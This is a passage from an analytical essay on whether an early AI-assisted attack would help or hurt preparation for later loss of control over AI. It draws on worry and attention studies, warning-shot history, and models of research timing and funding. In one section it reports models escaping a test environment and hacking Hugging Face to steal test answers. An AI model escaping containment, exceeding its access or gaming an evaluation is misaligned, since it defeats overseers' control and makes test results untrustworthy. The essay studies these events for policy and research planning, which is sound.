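Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and June 2020. Their view of how serious climate change was did not change significantly on three of four measures. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 points on a five-point scale, a very small effect. Three months into lockdown, 55% said climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, while 33%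 said Covid-19 was. Other events between the surveys, including school strikes over the climate and wildfires in Australia, may have offset some loss of concern. A third of the original participants did not answer the second survey.

The same researchers found a very different pattern on Twitter. Among about 124 million tweets from the UK, the share containing "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% between March and August 2020. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, analysed all the links shared by Facebook users in the United States and found a larger fall. The median daily share of links about climate change was 0.25% before late March 2020 and 0.05% over the next four and a half months, a fall of 80%. The number of climate links fell too, so the drop was not just due to people sharing more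 about Covid-19.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. As worry about Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. An earlier poster on the project, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), describes about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. People who became more worried about Covid-19 tended to become more worried about climate change too.

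Some researchers find a fall in worry. Smirnov and Hsieh (2022), in *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry*, studied Twitter discussions from 2019 to 2021 and report results consistent with a finite pool. Climate tweets also expressed less fear and anger when the pandemic was severe, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. But the tone of tweets is an uncertain guide to worry, because people who kept tweeting about climate change during the worst weeks may have differed from those who stopped. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, describes the evidence for a finite pool of worry as mixed.

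The studies agree more about attention, which fell sharply. This result is more troubling for d, because a minister who is as worried as ever about loss of control but spends every working day on a pandemic will not pass a law about it. The effect may be short-lived, though. Spisak and colleagues found that climate links briefly recovered in autumn 2020, during record wildfires in the United States. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) later found that the association between severe Covid-19 and less worried climate tweets was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. A distraction of a year or two would matter a great deal if loss of control were two years away, but little if it were 20 years away.

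The 2020 poster shows that as attention to Covid-19 rose on Twitter and in the news, attention to climate change and terrorism fell, but attention to unemployment and the economy rose. People presumably saw job losses as part of the same crisis. An AI-assisted attack might therefore draw attention to loss of control if people saw both as problems with AI, and away from it if they saw the attack as a problem with terrorists or diseases. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) report that warnings about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern about AI rises when messages describe closer harms, such as lost jobs. A visible early harm could engage people whom abstract warnings had not reached, but their concern might not extend beyond that harm.

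#### From concern to budgets

None of these surveys tracked actual spending. *Credible Threat*, a study of how people see the pandemic and climate change, found that those who perceived a greater threat were more willing to support government spending on research to reduce it. But many popular programmes never receive funds. A government can also cut spending on a danger that voters still worry about because a more urgent one has used up the budget. To see whether a crisis diverts resources, researchers would have to examine grants, staff numbers and the time that legislatures spend on each subject.

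### Conflict and racing

A crisis could also make countries and companies less willing to slow down. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a scenario in which a terrorist uses AI to make a devastating bioweapon. AI companies might respond that the real danger had always been AI in the wrong hands, and that they must be allowed to quickly build an AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked a model into helping, they might say that the model was too stupid to notice and that the solution was a more intelligent one. In both cases, the companies would be using the attack to argue for faster progress, which could raise b.

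That scenario is hypothetical, but companies already make a similar argument about cyberattacks. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* quotes Anthropic's explanation that it continues to release models that attackers have misused because the same abilities make the models crucial for defence. The argument may well be correct about cyberattacks, but faster development of defensive AI could also bring forward the systems that people might lose control of.

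If a hostile state carried out the attack, the pressure to race would be stronger. According to the post, people would then direct their anger at the enemy and very little of it at the technology. Military leaders who saw AI win battles would want more of it. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that worry about climate change falls during armed conflicts, so a war might also reduce attention to slower dangers just when the race was fastest.

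Rivalry with China has already entered the debate over AI incidents that had nothing to do with China. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that, at a US Senate subcommittee hearing in September 2026 on attacks by AI agents, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead. The behaviour of agents developed by OpenAI, an American company, had prompted the hearing.

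### Warnings that people act on

A warning shot, as AI researchers use the term, is a harmful but survivable event that reveals a greater danger. Those who hope for one have a reasonable argument. *Preparing for a warning shot*, an EA Forum post, observes that governments usually respond to demonstrated failures and find it hard to justify rules against abstract future ones. After a concrete incident, pauses in development or compulsory oversight that had looked politically impossible may become open to discussion. *Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk* relied on a related hope, that serious misuse would slow AI research.

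History offers some support. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn’t Sci-Fi* describes an early internet worm that spread much further than its maker intended and led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team. Within five months of the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in April 1986, governments agreed on two treaties, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected. They already had the International Atomic Energy Agency to draft the treaties, and the source of the radiation was clear. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 produced no treaty, but it led American nuclear operators to create an inspection body that became a model for an international one after Chernobyl.

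*Warning shots for AI existential risk* doubts that an AI-assisted pandemic would work so well as a warning. It lists eight conditions for a successful warning, among them that the event happens early enough, people blame AI for it, they turn against further AI development, and a suitable policy is ready. A pandemic would be shocking and sudden, but scientists still disagree about the origin of Covid-19, and it would be even harder to show that a pathogen's maker had relied on AI. The company whose model helped might have deleted the conversations or want to hide them, and a careful attacker could divide the work among several accounts or use a model that nobody monitors. Even if investigators proved that AI had helped, people might demand better vaccines and stockpiles instead of limits on AI.

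In *The myth of AI “warning shots” as cavalry*, Elmore (2025) calls it a fantasy that small disasters will bring the AI safety movement easy support. Elmore argues that advocates who just wait for such a disaster would gain little from it, because people also need someone to explain what it means.

#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to the test they were taking. *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) reports that several AI safety experts saw the incident as the warning that researchers had long predicted. Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research tests AI models for safety, said it should make people take loss of control seriously. Connor Leahy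 of Control AI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, said people in Washington were already "freaking out quite a bit".

Politicians responded quickly. Within days, members of the House of Representatives unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky AI models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senators of both parties demanded information from OpenAI (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*). But at the end of September the White House and six large companies agreed on a plan based on independent audits and internal controls, which Duball describes as continued self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to set standards for their controls in January (Stan,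 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Nearly five months after the break-in at Hugging Face, the United States had voluntary audits, whereas governments were about to adopt two binding treaties at the same point after Chernobyl.

The break-in may not have caused even this response. The Trump administration had already issued two directives taking a more cautious approach to AI in early June (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). Kahn and Forlini trace the change to April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model whose skill at finding weaknesses in software alarmed security officials. In September, people familiar with negotiations over a bipartisan Senate safety bill said its main motivation was an Anthropic researcher's resignation (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).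 The model's introduction and the resignation harmed nobody directly, yet they seem to have influenced policy at least as much as the break-in did.

This matters for d because the right comparison is with a world that avoids the crisis but still gets milder warnings. *Warning shots*, a 2026 blog post, argues that milder warnings can be enough. It calls the hope for a deadly incident grim and says that politicians will act once they understand that AI could kill them too, just as governments grasped the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one. A commenter replied that most people change their minds only after something visceral, though a vivid fictional scenario might be enough. If either is right, a deadly crisis teaches society little that it couldn't learn without one, and d is less negative than people who hope for such a crisis suppose.

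The break-in also shows that one event can support opposite policies. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to defend itself because American models refused requests that looked too much like attacks. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University wanted the United States to support open models that could compete with China's, while Robert Trager of Oxford University expected governments to restrict such models. Unrestricted models might help people defend against another intrusion, but they might also help a bioterrorist.

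### Whether Covid-19 left the world better prepared

If crises reliably improve preparation, Covid-19 should have most clearly improved preparation for another pandemic. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* estimates that Covid-19 killed between 15 million and 35 million people, so everyone had evidence of the danger.

Earlier outbreaks had already given warnings. After SARS in 2003, governments revised the International Health Regulations to strengthen the duty to report outbreaks. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 led to calls for better coordination but no new binding treaty. Covid-19 then overwhelmed many of the systems that should have improved after these warnings, and a commission of the medical journal *The Lancet* called the result a "massive global failure".

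The response to Covid-19 went further. Scientists developed vaccines very quickly and shared genetic data on the virus as it changed. Governments revised the health regulations again in 2024 and in 2025 adopted the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement, the first binding global treaty devoted to pandemic preparedness. But the agreement has no direct means of enforcement. Governments also adopted it without the United States and before settling how countries would share pathogen samples and the benefits from them. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, considers the world better prepared in some important respects but still weak in others.

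*Warning shots for AI existential risk* is more pessimistic. It finds that societies have done surprisingly little about measures that would protect against almost any airborne disease, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning indoor air. The two judgements are compatible, because Covid-19 led to better vaccine technology and stronger rules, but governments did far less than such a death toll would justify. This suggests a modest improvement in readiness for the next pandemic, which is weak evidence for a large negative d.

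Its relevance to loss of control is weaker still. What people learn from a pandemic is about pandemics, so it can help with a different danger only through defences or institutions that serve both. A law requiring AI companies to test models, secure them against theft and report incidents might reduce both dangers, and a biological attack could lead to such a law if people blamed AI for the attack. An incident like the one at Hugging Face is more directly relevant to loss of control, because the models acted without being told to attack. Whether d is positive or negative may therefore depend on which early crisis happens.

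The time between the two dangers also matters. Governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021 and adopted it about three and a half years later. Attention to climate change, by contrast, began to fall within weeks of the pandemic's start. If loss of control came only two years after an attack, the distraction would do its harm before a treaty that slow could help. If it came 15 years after, the distraction might have faded while laws and defences remained, unless governments had let those decay too.

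### Evidence that would settle the sign

To measure d, experts should estimate b in two worlds that are identical until the day of the attack, which succeeds in one and which the police stop at the last minute in the other. Asking them only to compare a world with an early attack to a world without one could be misleading. An attack is more likely where AI is advancing quickly and safeguards are poor, and both conditions also make loss of control more likely. Experts might therefore give a higher b for the world with the attack even if they thought the attack itself would have no effect.

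Researchers could also compare how governments and companies respond to real attacks that succeed and to similar ones that narrowly fail. They could track spending on loss-of-control research, the number of people working on it, the rules that governments enforce and how quickly companies release more capable models. Comparing misuse with incidents in which AI systems act on their own would show whether the lessons of one carry over to the other. The records would have to cover several years, since a burst of hearings and bills may have no lasting effect. Survey experiments could help too, if they described a realistic attack and asked people to divide a fixed budget between dangers.

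All this could show whether a crisis increases or reduces preparation for loss of control. To find the size of d, researchers would also need to know how much a given law or increase in spending lowers b, which no one has measured.

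## Does an extra unit of work achieve more against the earlier risk?

Without direct measurements, anyone choosing between the two risks has to estimate how much extra work would achieve against each. In the 2015 report, Cotton-Barratt bases this estimate on the total work each risk will have received by the time it arrives. People have less time to work on a risk that arrives early, so if each extra year of work achieves less than the one before, the next year should achieve more against the earlier risk.

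### Problems of unknown difficulty

It is harder to predict how much work a research problem will take than how much it would cost to give every child a laptop. Making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their makers intend might take 1,000 years of researchers' time or 100,000, and nobody can say which is closer. In an essay on problems like this, Cotton-Barratt assumes that each one is solved completely once the work reaches some threshold, and that any less work achieves nothing. People who don't know even the order of magnitude should think the threshold about as likely to lie between 100 and 1,000 researcher-years as between 1,000 and 10,000.

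The chance of success then grows with the logarithm of the total work, x:

**chance of success = ln(x ÷ lowest plausible threshold) ÷ ln(highest ÷ lowest plausible threshold)**

If the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 100,000 researcher-years, a total of 1,000 gives a one in three chance of success, and 10,000 gives two in three. The chance that one more researcher-year reaches the threshold is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total. It is about one in 7,000 when the total is 1,000 and one in 70,000 when the total is 10,000. Cotton-Barratt also gets a multiple of 1/x from the Pareto distribution, another common way of representing ignorance, which allows for thresholds of any size.

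Here x is all the work people will do before the deadline, including work that nobody has started yet. An extra year of work changes the outcome only if the problem needs slightly more work than everyone else will do. If it needs less, other people will solve it anyway, and if it needs much more, the extra year won't be enough.

Suppose the attack is three years away and loss of control is 15 years away. If 500 researchers work on each now and both groups grow by 20% a year, they will have done about 1,800 researcher-years of work on the attack before it comes, and about 36,000 on loss of control. If we are equally uncertain how hard the two problems are, an extra researcher-year is about 20 times as likely to solve the attack problem as the loss-of-control problem. If neither group grows, the totals are 1,500 and 7,500, and the ratio falls to five.

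Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. With a at 2% and b at 20%, as before, eliminating b would gain 19.6% of V, while eliminating a would gain 1.6%, about a twelfth as much. The next researcher should therefore work on the attack if the groups are growing and on loss of control if they aren't. In both cases, the deaths in a survivable attack and any rise in b it caused would be reasons to work on the attack.

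### Two models that disagree

Cotton-Barratt's report applies this reasoning to two timelines for AI: within 20 years (the sooner case) and 20 to 70 years away (the later case). It contains two models, designed to err in opposite directions.

In the direct model, work done today has no effect on how much other people do. The value of a unit of work on the sooner case, divided by the value of a unit on the later case, is then the product of three ratios:

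**(probability of sooner ÷ later) × (relevance of present work to sooner ÷ later) × (total work on later ÷ sooner)**

Relevance accounts for nearsightedness, meaning that work done now may suit a distant problem less well. The full version in the appendix includes another ratio, which compares how widely each problem's difficulty might range. Cotton-Barratt drops this ratio because it is seldom large. Even if one problem's difficulty ranged over six orders of magnitude and the other's over three, including the ratio would only double the result.

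In the growth model, work leads to more work, because a researcher who trains students or interests a funder adds to what the field does in every later year. Cotton-Barratt assumes that work on each case grows exponentially, so raising the total so far by 1% also makes it 1% higher at the deadline. How much an extra unit of work achieves in the sooner case, relative to the later one, is then the ratio of their probabilities (sooner to later) multiplied by the ratio of work done so far (later to sooner).

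Colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute supplied the figures. They gave eight estimates of the probabilities after a discussion, and five estimates of each of the other ratios without discussing them first.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, sooner ÷ later | 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, sooner ÷ later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work by the deadline, later ÷ sooner | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
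| Work done so far, later ÷ sooner | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the direct model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3, so a unit of work is worth about three times as much on the sooner case. The growth model gives 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, so a unit is worth about one and a half times as much on the later case.

The two models give different answers because the deadline affects the result only in the direct model. Suppose people have done 1,000 researcher-years of work on each case, and the total will reach 2,000 if AI comes soon and 40,000 if it comes later. In the direct model, adding 10 researcher-years now adds 10 to the final total, which is 0.5% of the sooner total but only 0.025% of the later one. In the growth model, those 10 grow with the rest of the work, to 20 in the sooner case and 400 in the later case, or 1% of the total in each. With logarithmic returns, 1% more work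 raises the chance of success by the same amount whatever the total, here about 0.14 percentage points. The longer wait therefore no longer counts against the later case, and the sooner case's only remaining advantage is that people have neglected it so far. That advantage is a factor of three, which isn't enough to make up for the sooner case being about a fifth as likely.

Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie between the two models. Real work does influence other people, but no field grows exponentially for 70 years, and assuming otherwise favours the later case. Some work fits one model better than the other. Fixing a known weakness in next year's safeguards has nearly all direct value, while the value of starting a doctoral programme comes almost entirely from helping the field grow. Cotton-Barratt concludes that people who work on the later case should choose projects mainly for how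 much attention and further work they will attract. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* also accepts that AI would be a more neglected problem if it arrived sooner, but lists the chance to build up resources as one advantage of a later date.

Cotton-Barratt also thinks the models weakly support putting more work into the sooner case. They more firmly support the conclusion that work on the two cases has broadly similar value, since neither is several orders of magnitude more valuable than the other. An unusually good project on one is therefore likely to do more than a typical project on the other.

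### How far the guesses can move the answer

That conclusion holds for the median estimates but not for every combination. In the direct model, using the lowest estimate for each ratio gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. In the growth model, the range is 0.17 to 17. Perhaps nobody held all the extreme views at once, but Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that replacing one person's estimates with another's could turn a definite preference for the sooner case into a definite preference for the later one, and therefore sees value in more work on the estimates.

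Changing one estimate at a time is more informative. With the other ratios at their medians, the direct model still gives about 2.6 using the lowest estimate for probability, and 1.1 using the lowest for relevance. Only the lowest estimate for total work, a ratio of 1.4, reverses the result. The direct model favours the sooner case as long as the later case would receive at least three times as much work in all. The growth model's result is easier to reverse, because two of the five estimates of past work are high enough to make it favour the sooner case.

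Uncertainty about how much total work a problem will receive raises the expected value of an extra unit. Suppose the earlier problem is equally likely to receive 100 or 10,000 researcher-years. The average is about 5,000, but an extra year is worth as much as if the total were certain to be about 200, because nearly all its expected value comes from the case where the total is only 100. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt recommends averaging 1/x over the possible totals x, rather than averaging x first.

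The probabilities are out of date. "Sooner" meant before about 2035, and in the median estimate that period was roughly a fifth as likely as the following 50 years. With Ord's median of 2038 for transformative AI, the two periods are far closer to equally likely. If they were exactly equal and nothing else changed, the direct model would give 15 and the growth model 3, so both would favour the sooner case. But the sooner case is probably less neglected than it was. Cotton-Barratt suspected in 2015 that people avoided it because they would look silly if they spent 20 years preparing for something that never came, and that fear must be weaker now that so many forecasters expect powerful AI within a decade.

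Applying the direct model to a biological attack and to loss of control requires forecasting the total work that will be done on each. The answer depends more on this forecast than on anything else in the model, except perhaps the probabilities.

### When returns are not logarithmic

Cotton-Barratt warns that both models depend considerably on the assumption of logarithmic returns. The same assumption lies behind a rule of thumb popular in effective altruism, which multiplies a problem's importance by its tractability and its neglectedness. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an EA Forum post, defines tractability as the share of a problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. It defines neglectedness as the percentage increase that one more dollar provides, which is proportional to 1/x for a problem that already receives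 x dollars. Another post, *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, shows that treating importance and tractability as constants while x grows amounts to assuming logarithmic progress.

There is reason to expect whole fields, as well as single problems of unknown difficulty, to progress this way. A field might have ten problems that take about one year each, ten that take about 10 years and ten that take about 100, all equally useful to solve. Solving the easiest ten first would take about 10 years of work, the next ten 100 and the last ten 1,000, so each batch would take ten times as much work as the one before for the same benefit. Cotton-Barratt argues in an essay that this pattern should roughly hold whether researchers choose their problems perfectly or work on all of them at once.

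Returns are only roughly logarithmic. In one of the essay's examples, a field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, and researchers divide their time equally among those still unsolved. As total work rises from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the value of the next unit falls by a factor of 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would halve it. Cotton-Barratt thinks this difference is mostly an artefact of the example, since real fields tend to find new questions as they grow, but he accepts that the logarithmic approximation can fail at the beginning or end of a field.

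To see how much this matters, we can assume that the value of one more unit of work is proportional to 1/x^c. Returns are logarithmic when c = 1 and fall more slowly when c is smaller. We keep the median estimates, including a total for the later risk that is ten times the total for the sooner one.

| Exponent c | Effect of the tenfold difference on one unit | Direct model | Growth model |
|---|---|---|---|
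| 0 (returns never fall) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| 0.375 | 2.4 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 10 | 3.3 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | 32 | 10 | 2.1 |

Figures above 1 favour the sooner case. The direct model's figure moves to the other side of 1 if c falls below about 0.48, and the growth model's does if c rises above about 1.2. Such values are plausible. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) treats grantmaking as logarithmic by default but used an exponent of 0.375 for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities. A global health charity can often use extra money to provide more of the same treatment, so its returns fall slowly.

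Some of the work against a biological attack has roughly constant returns. A second million protective masks protects about as many people as the first, at about the same price, until everyone who needs one has one. An extra unit of this work therefore achieves little more when the work is neglected. The 1/x rule was made for research of unknown difficulty, which describes much of the work on loss of control better than it describes stockpiling. If the rule fits the research but not the stockpile, planners should estimate the stockpile's costs and benefits directly and compare the result with a 1/x estimate for the research.

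#### Efforts that are too small to help

An extra unit of work on a neglected problem can also achieve nothing. A commenter on the tractability post calls logarithmic returns "an ignorance prior", to be assumed only until we know more, and gives the Covid-19 vaccine as an example. Nobody had spent anything on it when the virus appeared, so by the 1/x rule the first few dollars should have been worth an enormous amount. But increasing spending from $1 million to $2 million could not have vaccinated billions of people, whereas increasing it from $100 billion to $200 billion might have. Early money can still be valuable if it attracts more, as in the growth model, though in this case far more than $2 million was obviously coming anyway.

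An early deadline makes this problem worse. Suppose a defence against the attack gives no protection until it has received 2,000 researcher-years of work, and only about 1,800 will be done before the attack comes. One more researcher would not change the outcome, but 70 more over the three years would finish the defence in time. Funders of the earlier risk therefore need to ask whether they can close the whole gap before the attack, since closing half of it would give no protection.

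Another commenter on the same post describes a more ordinary obstacle. The commenter researched adaptation to extreme heat as a possible cause for donors, but rejected it because no organisation worked on it. Someone could found one, but an earlier risk leaves less time to do so.

Even so, the post argues that tractability should rarely differ by more than a factor of 100 between problems that people can see some way to attack. If doubling the work on an ordinary problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, a problem ten times less tractable would need about 1,000 times the resources for the same 10%, and few soluble problems are that hard. A factor of 100 is still far larger than Cotton-Barratt's 3.3, so someone who knows that there is a good plan for dealing with one danger and not the other should give that more weight than either model.

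### What everyone else will do

Estimating how much work a risk will have received by its deadline mostly means predicting what other people will choose to work on. If enough of them will move to loss of control in time to fill the shortage there, an additional researcher can do more good by working to prevent the attack. If many of them work on preventing the attack instead, it will no longer be neglected, and an additional researcher will have less reason to choose it.

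The earlier risk is already attracting more resources. In October 2026 the British government put £100 million into a laboratory for AI and biosecurity, and OpenAI and Anthropic added up to £200 million in credits and access to their models (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). If contributions like this tripled the work done before the attack in the example above, from 1,800 researcher-years to about 5,500, loss of control would receive less than seven times as much work in total. That is below the twelvefold difference needed to justify working on the attack, so the next researcher should work on loss of control instead.

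Later work may also receive new money. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Chen (2026) notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic has since done so. Only part of this money would go to AI risks, and foundations need years to find good ways to spend it. Much more of it could therefore reach work on a danger 15 years away than on one three years away, which strengthens the case for spending today's money on the earlier risk.

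Forecasts of how much funding others will provide can be badly wrong, though. Chen suspects that many funders of AI safety depend heavily on the value of AI companies, and asked several people in the field how likely those companies were to lose, say, 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. If a crash also slowed AI progress, loss of control would be further off, but the people working to prevent it would have less money each year.

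#### One funder with the whole budget

The forecasting problem disappears if one funder controls all the spending, as in the model in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022). The funder holds all the money that the effective altruism community has set aside for AI risk. Each year it spends some on research and some on gaining influence over AI developers, and saves the rest at interest. Research and influence together determine how well prepared the world is when AGI arrives. The funder chooses the spending schedule that gives the best chance of success, averaged over the possible arrival dates.

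The chance of success in this model follows an S-shaped curve, so returns are not simply logarithmic. Extra preparation achieves little at first, then a great deal, then little again. A funder on the flat early part of the curve may do best to save until it can afford to reach the steep part.

Cook and Corlouer found that it was usually best to spend between 5% and 35% of the money each year in the decade to 2030, while the community was spending at most 3%. The highest rate applied when safety was hard and the median date for AGI was 2030. When safety was equally hard but the median date was 2050, the best rate fell to about 6.5%, because the funder had time to save. When Cook later allowed for uncertainty about nearly every input, the best constant rate was 4% to 6% a year.

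In the model, it also sometimes makes sense to prepare for a date other than the most likely one. A funder who expects AGI soon should usually not save in case it comes late. But saving makes sense if success is very unlikely on an early date but much more likely after a few decades of preparation, and little else could go wrong in the meantime. A funder who expects AGI around 2050 should still spend heavily now if research can't replace influence and influence either fades quickly or soon becomes much more expensive.

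All this concerns one danger with an uncertain date, so it doesn't show how to divide money between an attack and loss of control. The inputs are also rough. Cook reports thinking about each of the 40 or so for at least five minutes and "sometimes no more". The estimate of the available money started from about $32 billion in the whole community, including $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after the model came out.

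*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also gives one decision-maker control, a regulator who sets how an AI company divides its computing power between making models more capable, making them safer and serving customers. When the extra computing power for safety is taken from serving customers, the best plan under Gan's main assumptions uses it early. In a scenario where AI at full speed would have a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, this plan lowers the chance to 51%. The paper therefore also supports working early against a single danger, but it too leaves out other funders.

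Cook and Corlouer consider research by outsiders their model's biggest weakness, especially for people who expect AGI to take a long time. If outsiders do little, the funder can ignore them, and if they do a great deal, the funder's own schedule hardly matters. An early reader who had only skimmed the model thought the approach was largely right for someone who could direct the entire AI safety budget, despite mistakes serious enough to make the figures unreliable. But a funder who controls only part of the budget has to consider how the others will respond, which makes the problem game-theoretic.

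#### Sharing the work with others

How other funders respond can change which risk a charity should fund. Suppose a government will top up funding for work on preventing the attack to £100 million. If a charity gives £50 million to this work, the government gives £50 million less and spends the difference on roads, so the charity has added nothing to the work. The charity should put all its money into loss of control, however neglected the attack looked before the government acted. If the government instead matched every pound the charity gave, each of those pounds would pay for two pounds' worth of work on preventing the attack.

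In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) studies such a game among funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest versions, the less patient funders pay for everything early on, and the patient ones spend nothing until later. This gives the less patient an advantage, since they can spend their money on the years they care about most and leave the later years to others. A patient funder with a small share of the money has the most to gain from waiting, because it can do little now, while others are spending freely, but its savings could pay for a large part of the work once the others' money has run out.

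If governments and companies mostly care about the next few years, a patient charity might leave the attack to them and save its money for work on loss of control. It is less clear whether the charity should also wait to spend that money. Trammell's funders differ only in how much they discount the future and can go on spending indefinitely, whereas a charity saving for loss of control has to spend early enough for the work to help. If loss of control happens sooner than expected, any money the charity hasn't spent will have done nothing to protect people.

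## How much early work on a distant risk is wasted?

A charity that waits also has time to learn what to fund. Ord's 2014 essay gives nearsightedness, meaning that people see distant dangers less clearly, as the main reason to delay work on them.

Ord imagines someone who believes that AI is the largest existential risk and spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. Later discoveries could make that decade much less useful. Another risk might turn out to matter more than AI, or another part of the AI problem more than self-improvement. Regulation might have been a better approach than technical research. Ordinary AI researchers might have solved the problem anyway, or developed tools that made it easy.

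For these reasons, Ord finds it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. He was guessing about a danger that seemed far off at the time. In a survey he cites, the median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave it the same chance by 2050.

A few moderate doubts can produce a penalty this large. Suppose each of four things has a 55% chance of being true: the researcher chose the right risk, they chose the right part of it, nobody else would have done the work, and later tools would not have made it easy. If these chances are independent, the work keeps its value only 9% of the time. If each chance is 80%, which may be more realistic for a danger five years away, the figure is 41%.

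Ord's penalty compares research now with research later on the same danger. Someone choosing between work on a biological attack and work on loss of control has to compare present research on each, because researchers can't save this year's working hours until the later danger is closer. In the earlier example, eliminating the risk of loss of control was worth about 12 times as much as eliminating the existential risk from the attack. That advantage would shrink to 1.2 times if research on loss of control kept only a tenth of its value and research on the attack kept all of it. But a tenfold penalty may be too large, because none of the colleagues who gave Cotton-Barratt estimates in 2015 thought present work was more than three times as relevant to the sooner case as to the later one.

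### Work that gains from an early start

Ord describes four kinds of work that are worth more when done early. One is course setting, which means finding out whether an effort is heading in the right direction and changing course if not. If a movement would otherwise spend 20 years training specialists when it needs generalists, discovering this after two years prevents 18 years of the wrong training, while discovering it after 15 prevents only five.

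Self-improvement also brings benefits for longer if it comes early. Ord uses the term for any lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep, such as a university degree, better time management or political influence. An organisation can improve itself too, for instance by becoming less likely to collapse.

Investing money or recruiting people early can increase the money or labour available later. Money that earns a few per cent a year above inflation can buy about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Recruitment can increase labour faster, and Ord thinks an extra hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. But a movement's growth slows once the people easiest to interest have joined, and growing too quickly could change its values or make it more likely to collapse.

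The remaining kind is work with serial depth, where each stage has to wait for the one before. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, no matter how many builders there are, and some research may be similar. Ord is least certain about this reason for starting early. The business examples he knows of suggest a head start of a couple of years at most, and starting earlier increases the chance of working on the wrong problem.

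Nearsightedness reduces the value of general resources much less than that of specific research. If loss of control turned out to be a smaller danger than expected, a charity could spend the money it had raised on preventing pandemics, but nobody could do much with a safety method for a kind of AI that no one builds. Research with serial depth is fully exposed to this loss of value because it is specific and has to start early.

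In 2014 Ord therefore recommended that people working on existential risk spend more of the next decade on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave more of the research on specific risks until later. A commenter on Ord's essay objected that a movement needs research to grow around, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it. Researchers also learn things from concrete work that they can't learn from planning, and the movement might not last long enough to do the research later. Ord accepts some early research for similar reasons, since it can show whether a risk is credible, win academic respect and help with fundraising.

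When EA Forum users discussed the essay again in January 2026, one commenter argued that effective altruists should have invested more in growth and less in research over the previous decade, because they still had too few talented people and too little power. Only a few people replied, so the discussion is weak evidence about whether Ord's advice was right, and what happened to the research is better evidence.

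### What became of early alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. Before about 2020, they had to guess what advanced AI would look like, and few expected it to come from large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text. According to *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), experiments on AI systems have since come to dominate the field, and many use language models.

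#### Learning goals from behaviour

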